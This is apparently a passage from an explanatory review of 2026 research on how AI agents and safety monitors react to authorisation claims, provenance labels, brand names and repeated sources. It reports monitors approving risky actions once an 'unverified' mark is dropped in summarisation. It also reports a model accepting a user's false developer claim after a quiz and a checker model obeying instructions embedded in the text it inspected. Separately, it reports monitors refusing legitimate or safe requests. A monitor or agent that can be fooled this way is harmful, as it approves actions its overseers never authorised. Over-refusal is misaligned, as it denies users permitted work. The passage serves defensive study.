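Other experiments have tested whether models give the right weight to a source's identity. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a message such as "the expense is approved" and can pay, ask for confirmation or do nothing. In one study of 24 tasks, the researchers added proof of the sender's identity and of its delegated right to approve. When a false message carried this proof, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action, such as paying, 33 to 42 percentage points more often than when the message was unsigned. For Nemotron 3 Super, the increase was 33 to 38 points. The increases were about as large when the message was true.

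The gains are similar partly because of the study's design, in which the agent saw the same text whether the message was true or false and couldn't tell the difference. The useful finding is how much authentication increased the agents' reliance on the message. A company may want that increase if its approvers are reliable, but someone who steals an approver's key benefits equally.

In a later test of 60 tasks, proof of identity without the delegated right had mixed effects. Claude never acted on false messages and Llama 4 Maverick acted on them 98.3% of the time, whether or not they included the proof. The proof reduced Nemotron's rate from 50% to zero, but irrelevant metadata raised it to 83.3%, so Nemotron's response may have had little to do with identity.

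Labels on individual pieces of evidence also have some effect. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 450 tasks with conflicting information, such as two possible recipients for an email. Changing a conflicting statement's label from trusted to untrusted changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases. The models also had good evidence for the right answer, so many probably ignored the statement under either label. The change in the model's support for the right answer is more informative. A statement marked untrusted still lowered that support about half as much as one marked trusted.

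A familiar name can influence a model without any proof. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* presented models with equivalent news stories, research papers or products under different source names. Several models strongly preferred certain sources, and telling them to disregard the source mostly failed. Some preferences were sensible. For example, models favoured Best Buy, an electronics retailer, 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. The researchers warn that forgers could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted brand. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim changed models' answers far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief.

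Repetition can also make a claim seem more authoritative than it is. *LaunderBench* (2026) describes a research agent that calls a town's founding date widely documented, although every page that gives the date relies on one anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Several strong models and some cheap ones avoided this mistake.

### When the word "unverified" disappears

An agent may note that a claim is unconfirmed and later drop that note. Hu (2026) tested the effect of this in *Silence Is Endorsement*, using safety monitors, which are models that approve or refuse another agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. In one version, the monitor read that a planning agent asserted the action was authorised, with the mark "UNVERIFIED". In another, it read only that the action was authorised. The table shows how often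 five of the eleven monitors approved.

| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The first four monitors became more cautious when they saw the mark. Qwen2.5-3B did the opposite and approved almost everything once anyone claimed authorisation, even with the mark. Most of the models are small or old, so the rates may not apply to current monitors.

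Ordinary software can remove the mark showing that a note is unverified, even without an attacker. Hu had five models compress such notes for an agent's memory, and they dropped the unverified status in 36% to 90% of cases. Hu then built a chain in which one model summarised the request, another stored it in memory and a third decided whether to approve the action. Approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% with the original mark to 57–81%. A better summariser kept the wording 98% of the time, but in a smaller test monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. The summaries often put the authorisation first and moved the caveat to the end.

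A shopping agent could make the same mistake over several steps. It might record that Tarn Home claims the Brackley B1 is out of production, then shorten this to "B1 out of production" and drop the cheaper kettle from its list.

Telling monitors to reject unverified claims did not work reliably. It removed the problem for two Qwen models, made it worse for a third and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. The mark itself also led Qwen2.5-14B to refuse all 16 safe requests that carried it.

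### Letting software act on the result

These experiments are a reason to have software act on the result of a check rather than pass it to a model as more text. Larkfield's software can delete the sentence about the Brackley B1 before the agent reads it. The agent's own software can store "not confirmed" in a separate field that summarizing can't change, and refuse a payment that depends on the unconfirmed claim. Hu recommends attaching such a status to each claim but didn't build a system that does so.

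Zhu and colleagues tested the last step. When a message came with an invalid proof of approval, Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%. The payment software checked the proof itself and carried out none of these requests. Its design guaranteed this result, which is the reason to use such a check. A company can also require approval from two of three approvers, so that a thief needs two keys to approve a false claim, but the software will accept the claim if the thief has both.

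A model's own verdict shouldn't count as a check. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), five models rejected a user's claim to have developed them, but three accepted it after the user answered a quiz the model had written. The paper reports one staged conversation per model, so it shows only that the mistake can happen. The researchers asked two models about extra privileges, and both said the user had gained none.

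The main objection is that a standing check has to work out what a sentence means, while payment software only has to check whether a signature is valid. Louck and colleagues had two models look for claims about rivals in the same 600 pairs of real products. One flagged six pairs and the other four, but they agreed on only two. The model that marked sentences for deletion at first carried out a task written in the text it was inspecting, which is the kind of mistake it was supposed to prevent. After a first repair, it deleted the user's own criterion for choosing a package in 6 of 28 cases, and the researchers had to separate the task from the data.

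Some of the check's mistakes would be dangerous. It would delete another seller's true warning that the Tarn K2's base can catch fire, and the shopper would never see it. Louck and colleagues suggest giving recognised security teams authority over warnings about software. Larkfield could do the same for product-safety regulators, but the check would still delete anyone else's warning until a regulator confirmed it.

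These errors are a reason to limit what the software deletes and to keep a record that people can inspect. They are a weaker reason to let the agent decide, since it has to interpret the same sentence and may spend money as a result.

Platforms can reduce how much an agent has to interpret by putting important facts in separate fields, such as a "still in production" field that only a kettle's maker can set. The agent's software would have to enforce the field, because models don't reliably follow such fields on their own. When Louck and colleagues told Gemini to choose the package with the more recent date in its release field, Gemini still followed the false sentence in 45 of 72 cases. In one of them, it quoted both dates correctly but installed the older package.
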